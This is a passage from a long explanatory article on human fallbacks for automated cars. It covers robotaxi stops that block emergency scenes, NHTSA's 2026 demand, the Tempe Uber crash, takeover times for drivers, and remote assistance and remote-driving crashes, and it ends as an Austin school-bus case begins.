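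They conclude that outside help looks indispensable, at least while automated cars are new. In the longer term they want cars to restart without help, which they consider technically possible but difficult. Their study covers privately owned cars, and they expect extra problems with fleets. For example, if many cars stop at once, there may not be room for them all on the shoulder.

The standard would not necessarily have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. It governs what happens after a car reaches a minimal risk condition, and the Cruise car's software classified its stop as only a pause on the way to one. A rule about restarting would have to cover such pauses too, at least after a collision.

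A car that needs a person to restart it after it stops still depends on human help. Stopping gives that person more time, which is very valuable in an emergency, but it works as a fallback only if someone is available afterwards. A company that relies on stopping must therefore count the operators and recovery crews as part of its safety system.

### When the stopped car is the problem

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 incidents from news reports, public hearings and city documents. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In Austin, Texas, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their safety procedure required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a Waymo stopped near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, in the way of an emergency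 medical vehicle, until first responders steered it away by hand. The paper also mentions a power cut in San Francisco when cars stopped abruptly and other drivers had to swerve around them.

The researchers classify the failures by the parts of the driving system they blame: perception (recognising what is there), planning (choosing what to do) and control (carrying it out). They gave seven of the 11 incidents two labels. Perception appears five times, planning six and control seven, so no single part accounts for most of the labels.

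These labels are a rough guide. The paper lists the Cruise collision under perception and control, but Exponent also found that the software had chosen the wrong response, which is a planning error. The paper also attributes the woman's extra injuries to the car's sudden stop, but the dragging began because the car moved off again. Several of the other incidents are not failed stops, including one in which a car drove away from police officers during a traffic stop and a blockage involving a food-delivery robot. The researchers say their sample is small and no central reporting system exists, so nobody can use the sample to estimate how often a stop causes trouble.

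Their main proposal is that cars should be able to take directions from people at the scene. They cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. A car at 25 mph travels about seven metres in that time, which would often be acceptable. But the tests used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions, and it is unclear how well the method would work in smoke or bad weather.

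The car would also need to estimate whether the person waving has the authority to direct traffic, since an officer can send a car through a red light but a passer-by can't. The researchers suggest giving the planning software separate estimates of what the gesture means and whether the person has that authority. They also want cars to follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", use published data on road closures, and get remote guidance when all this fails.

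Except for the data feeds and the remote guidance, these proposals all require the car to understand more about people. This is a problem for the argument that stopping can replace judgment, because near a shooting or a fire, a car can stop in a useful place only if it can tell who is in charge and what they need.

### The regulator's demand

On 8 July 2026 the US vehicle regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes. Others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, or had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", a term engineers use when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. Koopman applies the same idea to the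 Cruise collision.

The letter also rejects a common excuse by saying that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A city has fires and medical emergencies every day, so a large fleet will encounter them often.

The complaints in the letter call for different fixes. A car that drives into a fire scene should have stopped earlier, while a car that blocks an ambulance should have stopped somewhere else or kept moving. If cars stopped whenever they were unsure, fewer would drive into fire scenes but more would block ambulances.

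NHTSA told the companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reports that the demand specified no penalties, although the agency said it would continue to use its enforcement powers. The government was loosening federal rules at the same time to speed up the use of driverless cars, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

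The agency did not name any company. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in late May a Waymo partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas. Waymo did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment.

Waymo had largely answered earlier complaints by training first responders. Waymo (2024) put the number trained at more than 15,000, and *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports the company's figure of more than 35,000. The company has also launched a free online course with GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices. A firefighter who knows how to move a stalled car can clear the road sooner, but the firefighter still has to move the car, and the training does not stop cars from getting in the way.

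Waymo has changed its software too. According to Waymo's recall report (2026), the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The company began installing the update three weeks before NHTSA's letter. The improvement applies only in those zones, but NHTSA's complaint was about emergency scenes in general.

### Where is stopping enough?

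A stop is good enough if the car can stay where it is, without endangering anyone, until help arrives. On a quiet street with slow traffic and a free space at the kerb, a car could safely wait for an hour. The system needs little judgment there, because even an unnecessary stop only delays the passenger.

A clear hard shoulder is usually good enough as well. Kröger and Brettin consider it the least risky place to stop on a motorway in most cases, but warn that traffic can change and that the car should not stay longer than necessary. Light traffic helps because fewer drivers have to avoid the car and the car has more room to reach a better place.

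In a motorway lane, the car may have only seconds before someone hits it, and a remote operator could easily need longer than that to understand the scene. At a fire, the car can wait only until the next fire engine needs the space. On a rail crossing, it can wait only until the next train, which cannot steer around it and may not be able to brake in time. Tandon and colleagues note that San Francisco's transport agency has reported robotaxis blocking light rail and streetcars. An unsure car should stop before it reaches the tracks, but if it is already on them, it should keep going, even with a serious fault.

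Engineers can deal with some of these places in advance. Rail crossings appear on maps, so a programmer can forbid the car to stop on one. Brettin and colleagues propose a more general limit, under which a car may drive only where it can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre. This could rule out a stretch of motorway with no shoulder, even if the car could normally drive it without trouble. The car could still come across an emergency scene, because a fire can start on any street where it is allowed to drive. It then has to recognise what is happening and get out of the way, or someone has to come and move it.

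## Can a person in the driver's seat take over in time?

A person in the driver's seat can see the road directly, feel how the car is moving, and reach the wheel and pedals. They are better placed to help than a recovery crew or an operator in another city, so human correction should be most likely to work in this case.

Whether a person can take over in time depends largely on what they were doing just before the failure. A supervising driver should have been watching all along and only needs to react, but a standby driver may have been reading and first has to look up and work out what is going on.

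### Why attention falls when failures are rare

Long before self-driving cars, psychologists knew that people have trouble supervising machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator everything else. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both.

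She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but someone has to notice if the alarm breaks, and an operator who has never known it to fail will not be checking. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Staging extra failures to keep operators alert would only make them distrust the system.

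Taking over is also hard because manual skills fade without practice, so an operator who once ran the plant smoothly may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to have to take over when conditions are unusual, which is when the job takes the most skill. An operator who has not been running the plant knows little about what it has been doing. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to find this out.

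The comparison with driving is imperfect, because a road gives a driver more to look at than a control panel gives an operator. But the driver's job is harder in one respect, since most emergencies on the road develop within a few seconds. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown for a plant that could be left alone for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

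Her argument also implies that making a system more reliable can make the problem worse. Failures every ten minutes constantly remind the driver to pay attention, but if the system fails only once a year, almost every trip gives the driver another reason to think that watching is wasted effort.

### What Google saw on its cameras

Google ran into this problem with its own employees. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), volunteers in a trial that began in autumn 2012 used self-driving Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew they were on camera.

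The volunteers liked the cars, and one woman suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But one person turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Dave (2017) reports in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that 2013 footage showed people napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph.

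John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said the company gave up on driver takeover a couple of days after the napping incident. He said in Crider (2020) that Google had warned the volunteers it would take the car away from anyone who did not stay alert, and that it ended the project after a few weeks.

Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but one thing that discouraged it was the time drivers need to take over. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers took five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers almost 500 metres in 17 seconds. The company also doubted that drivers who had just taken the wheel would know enough about the surrounding traffic to make the right decision. Krafcik said they had "lost contextual awareness".

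The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much less attentive the volunteers were than ordinary commuters, some of whom also text at the wheel. Google also dropped the human driver because it wanted to carry people who cannot drive. But the volunteers had strong incentives to behave, since they had signed a promise to their employer and it was filming them. If people fall asleep even under those conditions, car buyers are unlikely to do much better.

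### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a trained operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timing of the last few seconds:

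- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected something about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. It kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each time it ignored the earlier positions. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path.
- 3.9 seconds before impact, the car came out of a curve onto a straight stretch, where a driver watching the road could have seen her.
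- 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second at this point, in case of a false alarm and so that the operator could take control.
- About one second before impact, the operator looked up.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, she began to steer. The car was going 39 mph when it hit the woman.

After the one-second wait, the software still did not brake as hard as it could. Uber had designed it to brake fully only if that would prevent a crash, and by then full braking could no longer prevent one.

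An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards it. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

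Uber was relying on her to catch whatever the software missed, and she had to see the danger for herself because the software could not have warned her in time. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A car at 44 mph covers about 24 metres in that time, and stopping under full braking on that road would have taken nearly 22 metres. By this rough calculation, an operator who waited for the software to recognise the emergency would have had about a tenth of a second to react.

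The programme had been streaming since before the trip began, and the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes before the crash, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not explain the operator's inattention. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward the previous year. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and she had probably learned from those trips that she could get away with not watching. The NTSB calls this "automation complacency" and cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed.

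Uber had also removed safeguards that might have stopped her. Its test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It rarely looked at footage from the cameras facing the operators, even though its occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

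Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking as well, because its radar could interfere with the test system's radar. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but the results support Bainbridge's view that failures this fast need an automatic response.

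### Sleeping drivers and the cameras that watch them

Carmakers have since given supervision to millions of ordinary drivers, without the three weeks of training that Uber gave its operators. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the videos in September. He asked, among other things, whether regulators had checked how well Tesla's safeguards work when something blocks the cabin camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat.

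The videos cannot show how often people fall asleep at the wheel, because some could be staged and most sleeping drivers are not filmed. But unless all the videos are staged, a Tesla will sometimes keep driving while the person at the wheel is asleep, at least for the length of a video.

These drivers do have failures to watch for. By October 2025, the federal vehicle regulator had 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws under Full Self-Driving, according to AP's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025). Some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The regulator's investigation covers about 2.9 million cars, so even if most incidents go unreported, many owners will never have seen such a failure, and their own experience gives them little reason to keep watching. In March 2026 the regulator stepped up a separate investigation into whether the system fails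 to detect problems or warn the driver in poor visibility.

The usual remedy is a camera that monitors the driver, but this can fail too. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustangs hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The crashes killed three people, and neither driver tried to brake, according to CBT News.

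Ford's monitoring system had not recognised that either driver was distracted. Fortune (2026) reports that the Texas driver only glanced at the road while searching for a charging station. The Pennsylvania driver appeared to be looking at a phone she was holding on top of the steering wheel. A camera that tracks gaze direction could easily mistake looking at a phone in that position for looking at the road behind it. Even a driver who is looking at the road may not be taking it in, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy out numbers without taking them in. The NTSB has called for driver monitoring that is better at detecting distraction.

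Advertising can make the problem worse. The same Fortune article describes a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct a symphony while talking to the children in the back. The NTSB's chair showed the commercial to illustrate her criticism.

### How a better system can be less safe

A supervised car's safety depends on how often the system fails and the driver does not catch it. This rate is the system's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the driver misses.

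Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. The driver knows it is unreliable, watches closely and misses only 1 percent of the mistakes, so one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system until it makes a mistake only once every 20,000 miles. The driver relaxes and now misses 30 percent of them. The car is less safe even though the system is twenty times more reliable, because a mistake now goes uncaught about every 67,000 miles.

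These figures are only illustrative. The table adds two more cases to show when an improvement helps.

| The system fails once every | The driver misses | A failure goes uncaught once every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| 20,000 miles | 30% | 67,000 miles |
| 20,000 miles | 5% | 400,000 miles |
| 200,000 miles | 100% | 200,000 miles |

A twentyfold improvement in the system makes the car safer as long as the share of failures the driver misses rises less than twentyfold, which in this example means it stays below 20 percent. If the system fails once every 200,000 miles, the car is safer than it was at the start even if the driver sleeps through every trip. The danger is greatest in between, when the system works well enough that the driver stops watching but still needs supervision.

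An average can also hide large differences between drivers. Suppose that on 95 percent of the miles the driver is attentive and misses 1 percent of failures, and on the other 5 percent the driver is asleep and misses all of them. Drivers then miss about 6 percent of failures overall, and sleeping drivers account for more than four-fifths of those misses. A carmaker could therefore prevent more misses by keeping a few people awake than by making everyone else slightly more attentive.

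The calculation assumes that drivers are as likely to be watching when a failure happens as at any other time. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Drivers may look up when traffic gets complicated, but they may also relax on quiet stretches of motorway, where they least expect a stationary vehicle.

### How long does a standby driver need?

A standby driver's job is easier in one way, because the system is supposed to detect the problem and prompt the driver to take over. The question is how much warning the driver needs.

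In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define takeover time as the time between the system's request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than a tenth of the way down. An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, which the review draws on, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

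At 30 metres a second, or about 67 mph, a car travels 90 metres in the three seconds it takes the driver to begin responding. If the driver then brakes firmly, the car needs about another 64 metres to stop.

Some drivers need much longer than average to take over, so a system designed around the average would leave them too little time. Heavy traffic also slowed drivers in one experiment, where young people with nothing else to do took 3.52 seconds on average, compared with 2.58 seconds in light traffic. The evidence on age is mixed. Older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds in one study, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger people, but another study found no significant difference.

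The *time budget* is the time between the request and the point where the system reaches its limit. The studies in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use seven seconds, although in one of them drivers still had a poor understanding of their surroundings. Liang and colleagues calculated that the recommended budgets left an average of six seconds after the driver's first input, which came about 2.65 seconds after the request. Most of the budget is therefore for understanding the situation and steering or braking safely once the driver has started to respond.

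Drivers given little warning tend to take over quickly but badly. In one experiment, they took 2.10 seconds to respond when they had five seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had seven, but the researchers recommended giving them at least seven. Drivers with too little time often overreact, for instance by braking or steering too sharply, while those with more time drive more steadily and crash less. Beyond a certain point, extra time stops helping, and drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

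It is hard to say exactly how well people drive after a takeover, because researchers have no agreed measure. Liang and colleagues list 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly may score well for staying far from a collision and badly for comfort.

Much of this research uses driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Real takeovers could be slower, because a study participant probably expects one within the hour, while an owner may have gone months without one. Four manufacturers recorded 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with an average time of only 1.14 seconds, but the people at the wheel were probably professional test drivers who were already watching the road. Their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone could put down a book and drive.

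Liang and colleagues suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a safety margin. A car could do this before the end of a mapped motorway, because the map shows the end miles in advance, but it cannot warn the driver ten seconds before a ladder falls off the lorry in front.

### The ten-second rule and Level 3 today

UN Regulation 157, the main international rule for Level 3 motorway systems, requires the system to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. When the system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started unless there is a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.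 It must also keep checking that the driver is available, for example by monitoring eye closure and head movements.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, so most drivers should be able to take over in time. At 30 metres a second, however, the car travels 300 metres in ten seconds, and the system has to drive that distance safely in the conditions that triggered the takeover request. If the driver never responds, the system also has to stop the car, possibly in a motorway lane.

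A Level 3 car that meets this rule therefore needs much of the same technology as a driverless car. The carmaker has to pay for that technology, but the buyer still has to stay awake in the driver's seat. This may help explain why Mercedes-Benz and BMW decided that Level 3 was not worth the cost.

The next Western attempts are due in 2028, when Ford and General Motors each plan to offer their first eyes-off system, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). With so few Level 3 cars on the road, there is probably too little real-world experience to check the simulator results.

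### When human supervision works

The best evidence that people can take over in time comes from those trained to do it as a job. In 2020, Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29 contacts that the operators had apparently prevented.

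The company ran the simulations itself, and they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved, but they are fairly direct evidence that takeovers can prevent crashes. The operators prevented only about one contact every 210,000 miles, so they must have stayed alert through a lot of uneventful driving, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Bainbridge. The data do not show what share of failures the operators missed, because the 18 actual contacts include some that an operator could do little about, such as being hit from behind.

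Working conditions probably explain much of the difference between these operators and Google's commuters. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two people per car and gave the one at the wheel no job except to watch the road and take over. It limited driving to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. Uber restarted testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so the early tests there could not show whether the changes would have worked on a 45 mph road like the one in Tempe.

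Most of these measures would be hard to copy in a private car, where the owner has no colleague in the passenger seat or supervisor who can end their shift. A camera and a chime are easy to install, and a strict system could probably wake a dozing driver or stop the car. But carmakers have a commercial reason not to make the monitoring too strict, because many people buy driving automation so they can relax.

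Tesla's broader argument that supervision works rests on a disputed claim by its executives that Full Self-Driving is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. If the figure were sound, it would be strong evidence, because it covers the software and the supervising driver together, including every time the driver was not paying attention. But Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026) reports that researchers told Reuters the comparison is unfair in two ways. Tesla counts its own crashes only if they set off an airbag, while the national figure includes much milder ones. It also compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

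In a letter to the regulator published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators warn that claims like this may influence how drivers use the software. A driver who believes the car is ten times safer than a person will see little point in supervising it.

### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether supervised driving can lead to a car that needs no supervision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls it a "false summit" to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone. It argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human drivers may "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations. For example, a driver who sees a closed ramp ahead might change lanes early, and the engineers would never find out whether the software would have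 driven into it.

Waymo has replaced the human supervisor with a second AI system, which checks every path the first one proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Software does not get bored, so this avoids the problem of falling attention. But Bainbridge's question about alarms still applies, because someone or something has to notice if the checking system is wrong. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who wrote the ten lessons, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car has no "refresh" button.

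Tesla is trying an approach that Waymo rejects. According to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Tesla trains its software on data from customers' cars and hopes to improve that same software until nobody needs to supervise it. The advantage is that millions of cars meet rare situations far more often than a few thousand robotaxis do, and Tesla may learn about a weakness each time a driver grabs the wheel.

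Waymo's history weakens its argument. Its cars drove millions of miles with operators before it removed them, and its 2020 simulations show that engineers can estimate what a car would have done if nobody had taken over. Supervised miles are clearly useful, even if engineers cannot learn everything from them. Tesla's approach has also led to at least some driverless service, since it has started to run taxis without safety staff. But in July 2026 Tesla reported a total of only 380,000 unsupervised miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. That is too few to show that Tesla's cars can drive reliably without human supervision.

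The stronger objection to Tesla's strategy is that it relies on ordinary owners to supervise the cars until the software can drive alone. Waymo used a limited number of paid operators for this while it improved its software. As Tesla's software gets better, owners will see less reason to keep watching, even though other people on the road still depend on them to do so.

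## What can a remote human do for a car with no driver?

The company that runs a driverless taxi can pay people in an office to help it. Like the trained operators in test cars, these people can work limited shifts under a supervisor. But they can't reach the brake pedal, and most of them don't see any of a trip until the car sends them a question.

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, and the other six companies sent their own letters. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the answers.

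### How does a car ask for help?

Suppose a Waymo comes up behind a lorry that has stopped in its lane, and the software cannot tell whether the driver is unloading or about to move off. According to Waymo's letter, a request for remote assistance goes like this:

1. The software sends a request. It does this when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on alone.
2. An assignment system passes the request to a free agent who has qualified for that type of question.
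3. The agent looks at the scene and replies. An easy request might be to check whether the car is empty or clean, and a harder one might be to suggest a path around an obstacle.
4. The software compares the reply with what the sensors now show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In a video that Waymo published, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.
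5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

The average wait for a reply is "a matter of seconds", and the software keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo adds that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. The lorry in the example might drive away, for instance. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police officers and towing.

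The other companies use variations on this. Motional's car stops and sends its plan to the agent, who can approve or replace it. The agent might, for instance, tell the car to make two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Zoox's staff can see what the car's sensors detect and what it intends to do next. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

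Agents respond to requests instead of watching an uneventful screen, so they largely avoid the attention problem Bainbridge described, but they can still get tired. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

The drawback, as Koopman warned, is that a car that misjudges a situation may never request help, and at Waymo no agent is monitoring the car.

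### Can a distant person drive the car?

Tesla's remote staff can advise the car too, but according to Tesla's letter they can also change its path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems or, as a last resort, drive it themselves. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to arrive.

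Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, one of the most dangerous places to wait. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. It is a borderline case between advice and driving, because the agent decides that the car should move but does not steer it continuously.

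Tesla's crash filings with NHTSA give some idea of how remote driving can go wrong. The company used to withhold its descriptions of these crashes as confidential, and was alone in withholding all of them, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It released them in May 2026. Together with a later filing, they include three crashes in which a remote operator was driving:

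- In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the employee on board asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, another employee in Austin asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a car in Houston needed help to leave a dead end and drove onto a grass slope. The remote operator hit a tree stump at about 2 mph while trying to free it.

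Electrek (2026) gives the speeds in Austin, and 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026) gives the details of the Houston crash, which injured nobody. The Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 crash reports to list the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". The count may have risen since. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in the data available in late November, though an intervention is not necessarily the cause of a crash.

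Both Austin cars had an employee behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Neither employee prevented the crash. The fence, the barricade and the stump were stationary, which suggests that the remote operators misjudged the car's position or surroundings. A delayed picture could have contributed, but the published descriptions do not show whether it did. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for remote driving, because the company has not disclosed how often its operators drive.

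The speed limit probably kept the damage small. It also means that Tesla can use remote driving to recover a stuck car, but not to help one in trouble at 40 mph.

### Why can't a remote helper prevent an imminent collision?

Senator Markey's questions paid particular attention to *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote person. His office collected these one-way figures, in milliseconds:

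| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, from US centres | 150 | not published |
| Waymo, from the Philippines | 250 | not published |
| Nuro | 200 | not published |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not published | not published |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that says its staff can drive a car remotely, so its latency figure would be the most useful. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to travel back. By Motional's figures, that takes 380 milliseconds, during which a car moves 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 11 metres at 65 mph.

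When a collision is imminent, however, most of the delay comes from the person. Suppose an agent is already watching the right car when a child runs out. The picture takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the agent takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. At 25 mph, the car travels 20 metres before it starts to brake. A connection with no delay would shorten that by only 3 metres.

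In practice the agent would not be watching. If a reply arrives five seconds after the request, the car will have covered 56 metres at 25 mph, or 145 metres at 65 mph. Software that can respond in a tenth of a second would have braked long before the reply arrived.

Waymo accepts this limit, stating in its letter that the requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", which is the system's job. That is a good reply to critics who worry about a few extra milliseconds of delay. But Waymo is also admitting that its passengers have no human fallback in the seconds before a crash, as the first premise of the argument for independent judgment assumes.

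The Santa Monica collision shows what a remote person can still do. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 only after the car had stopped, and later directed it to the kerb. Those are useful jobs, and the Cruise collision shows the value of having a person check the scene before the car moves. But Waymo also states in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an operator has confirmed it.

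Latency also came up in a dispute about Waymo's overseas staff. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and none of the other six companies has remote staff overseas. Waymo argues that distance matters much less than the route through the network, since its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office points out that the Philippine centres are 100 milliseconds slower. Light in a glass fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the 11,000 km from the Philippines to California, so distance probably explains much of the gap. But an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a conversation that lasts several seconds.

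The senator's objection to the agents' driving licences is more serious, because a person who answers questions about traffic signals needs to know what they mean. Agents in the Philippines hold local licences. Waymo trains them in American road rules, but they don't have to pass an American driving test.

### How often do humans help?

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles get human help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is "not material", because so many requests need no reply.

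Waymo's staffing puts a rough limit on how often its remote agents can reply to cars. In February 2026, the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. If each reply took 30 seconds and all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could give 8,400 replies an hour. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 in an average hour, so its cars could have received at most about one reply every three miles. The true rate must be lower, since agents also take breaks, wait for requests and deal with collisions.

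The ceiling rules out the possibility that people in an office secretly drive every Waymo, but it leaves a wide range for how often they help. A car that gets a human reply every five miles depends on people far more than one that gets a reply every 5,000 miles, and the fleet's good crash record would mean something different in each case. To judge how well the software would do alone, engineers need to know how often a person changed what it did.

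Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6 percent. The company presents this as progress, and its cars have probably become better at going around such obstacles. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, so without the total number of interactions, nobody can tell whether the cars now need less help.

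### The school bus in Austin

A Texas case shows most clearly what happens when the remote human is wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes it in detail.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. The road has no central barrier, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. It was light and the weather was clear.

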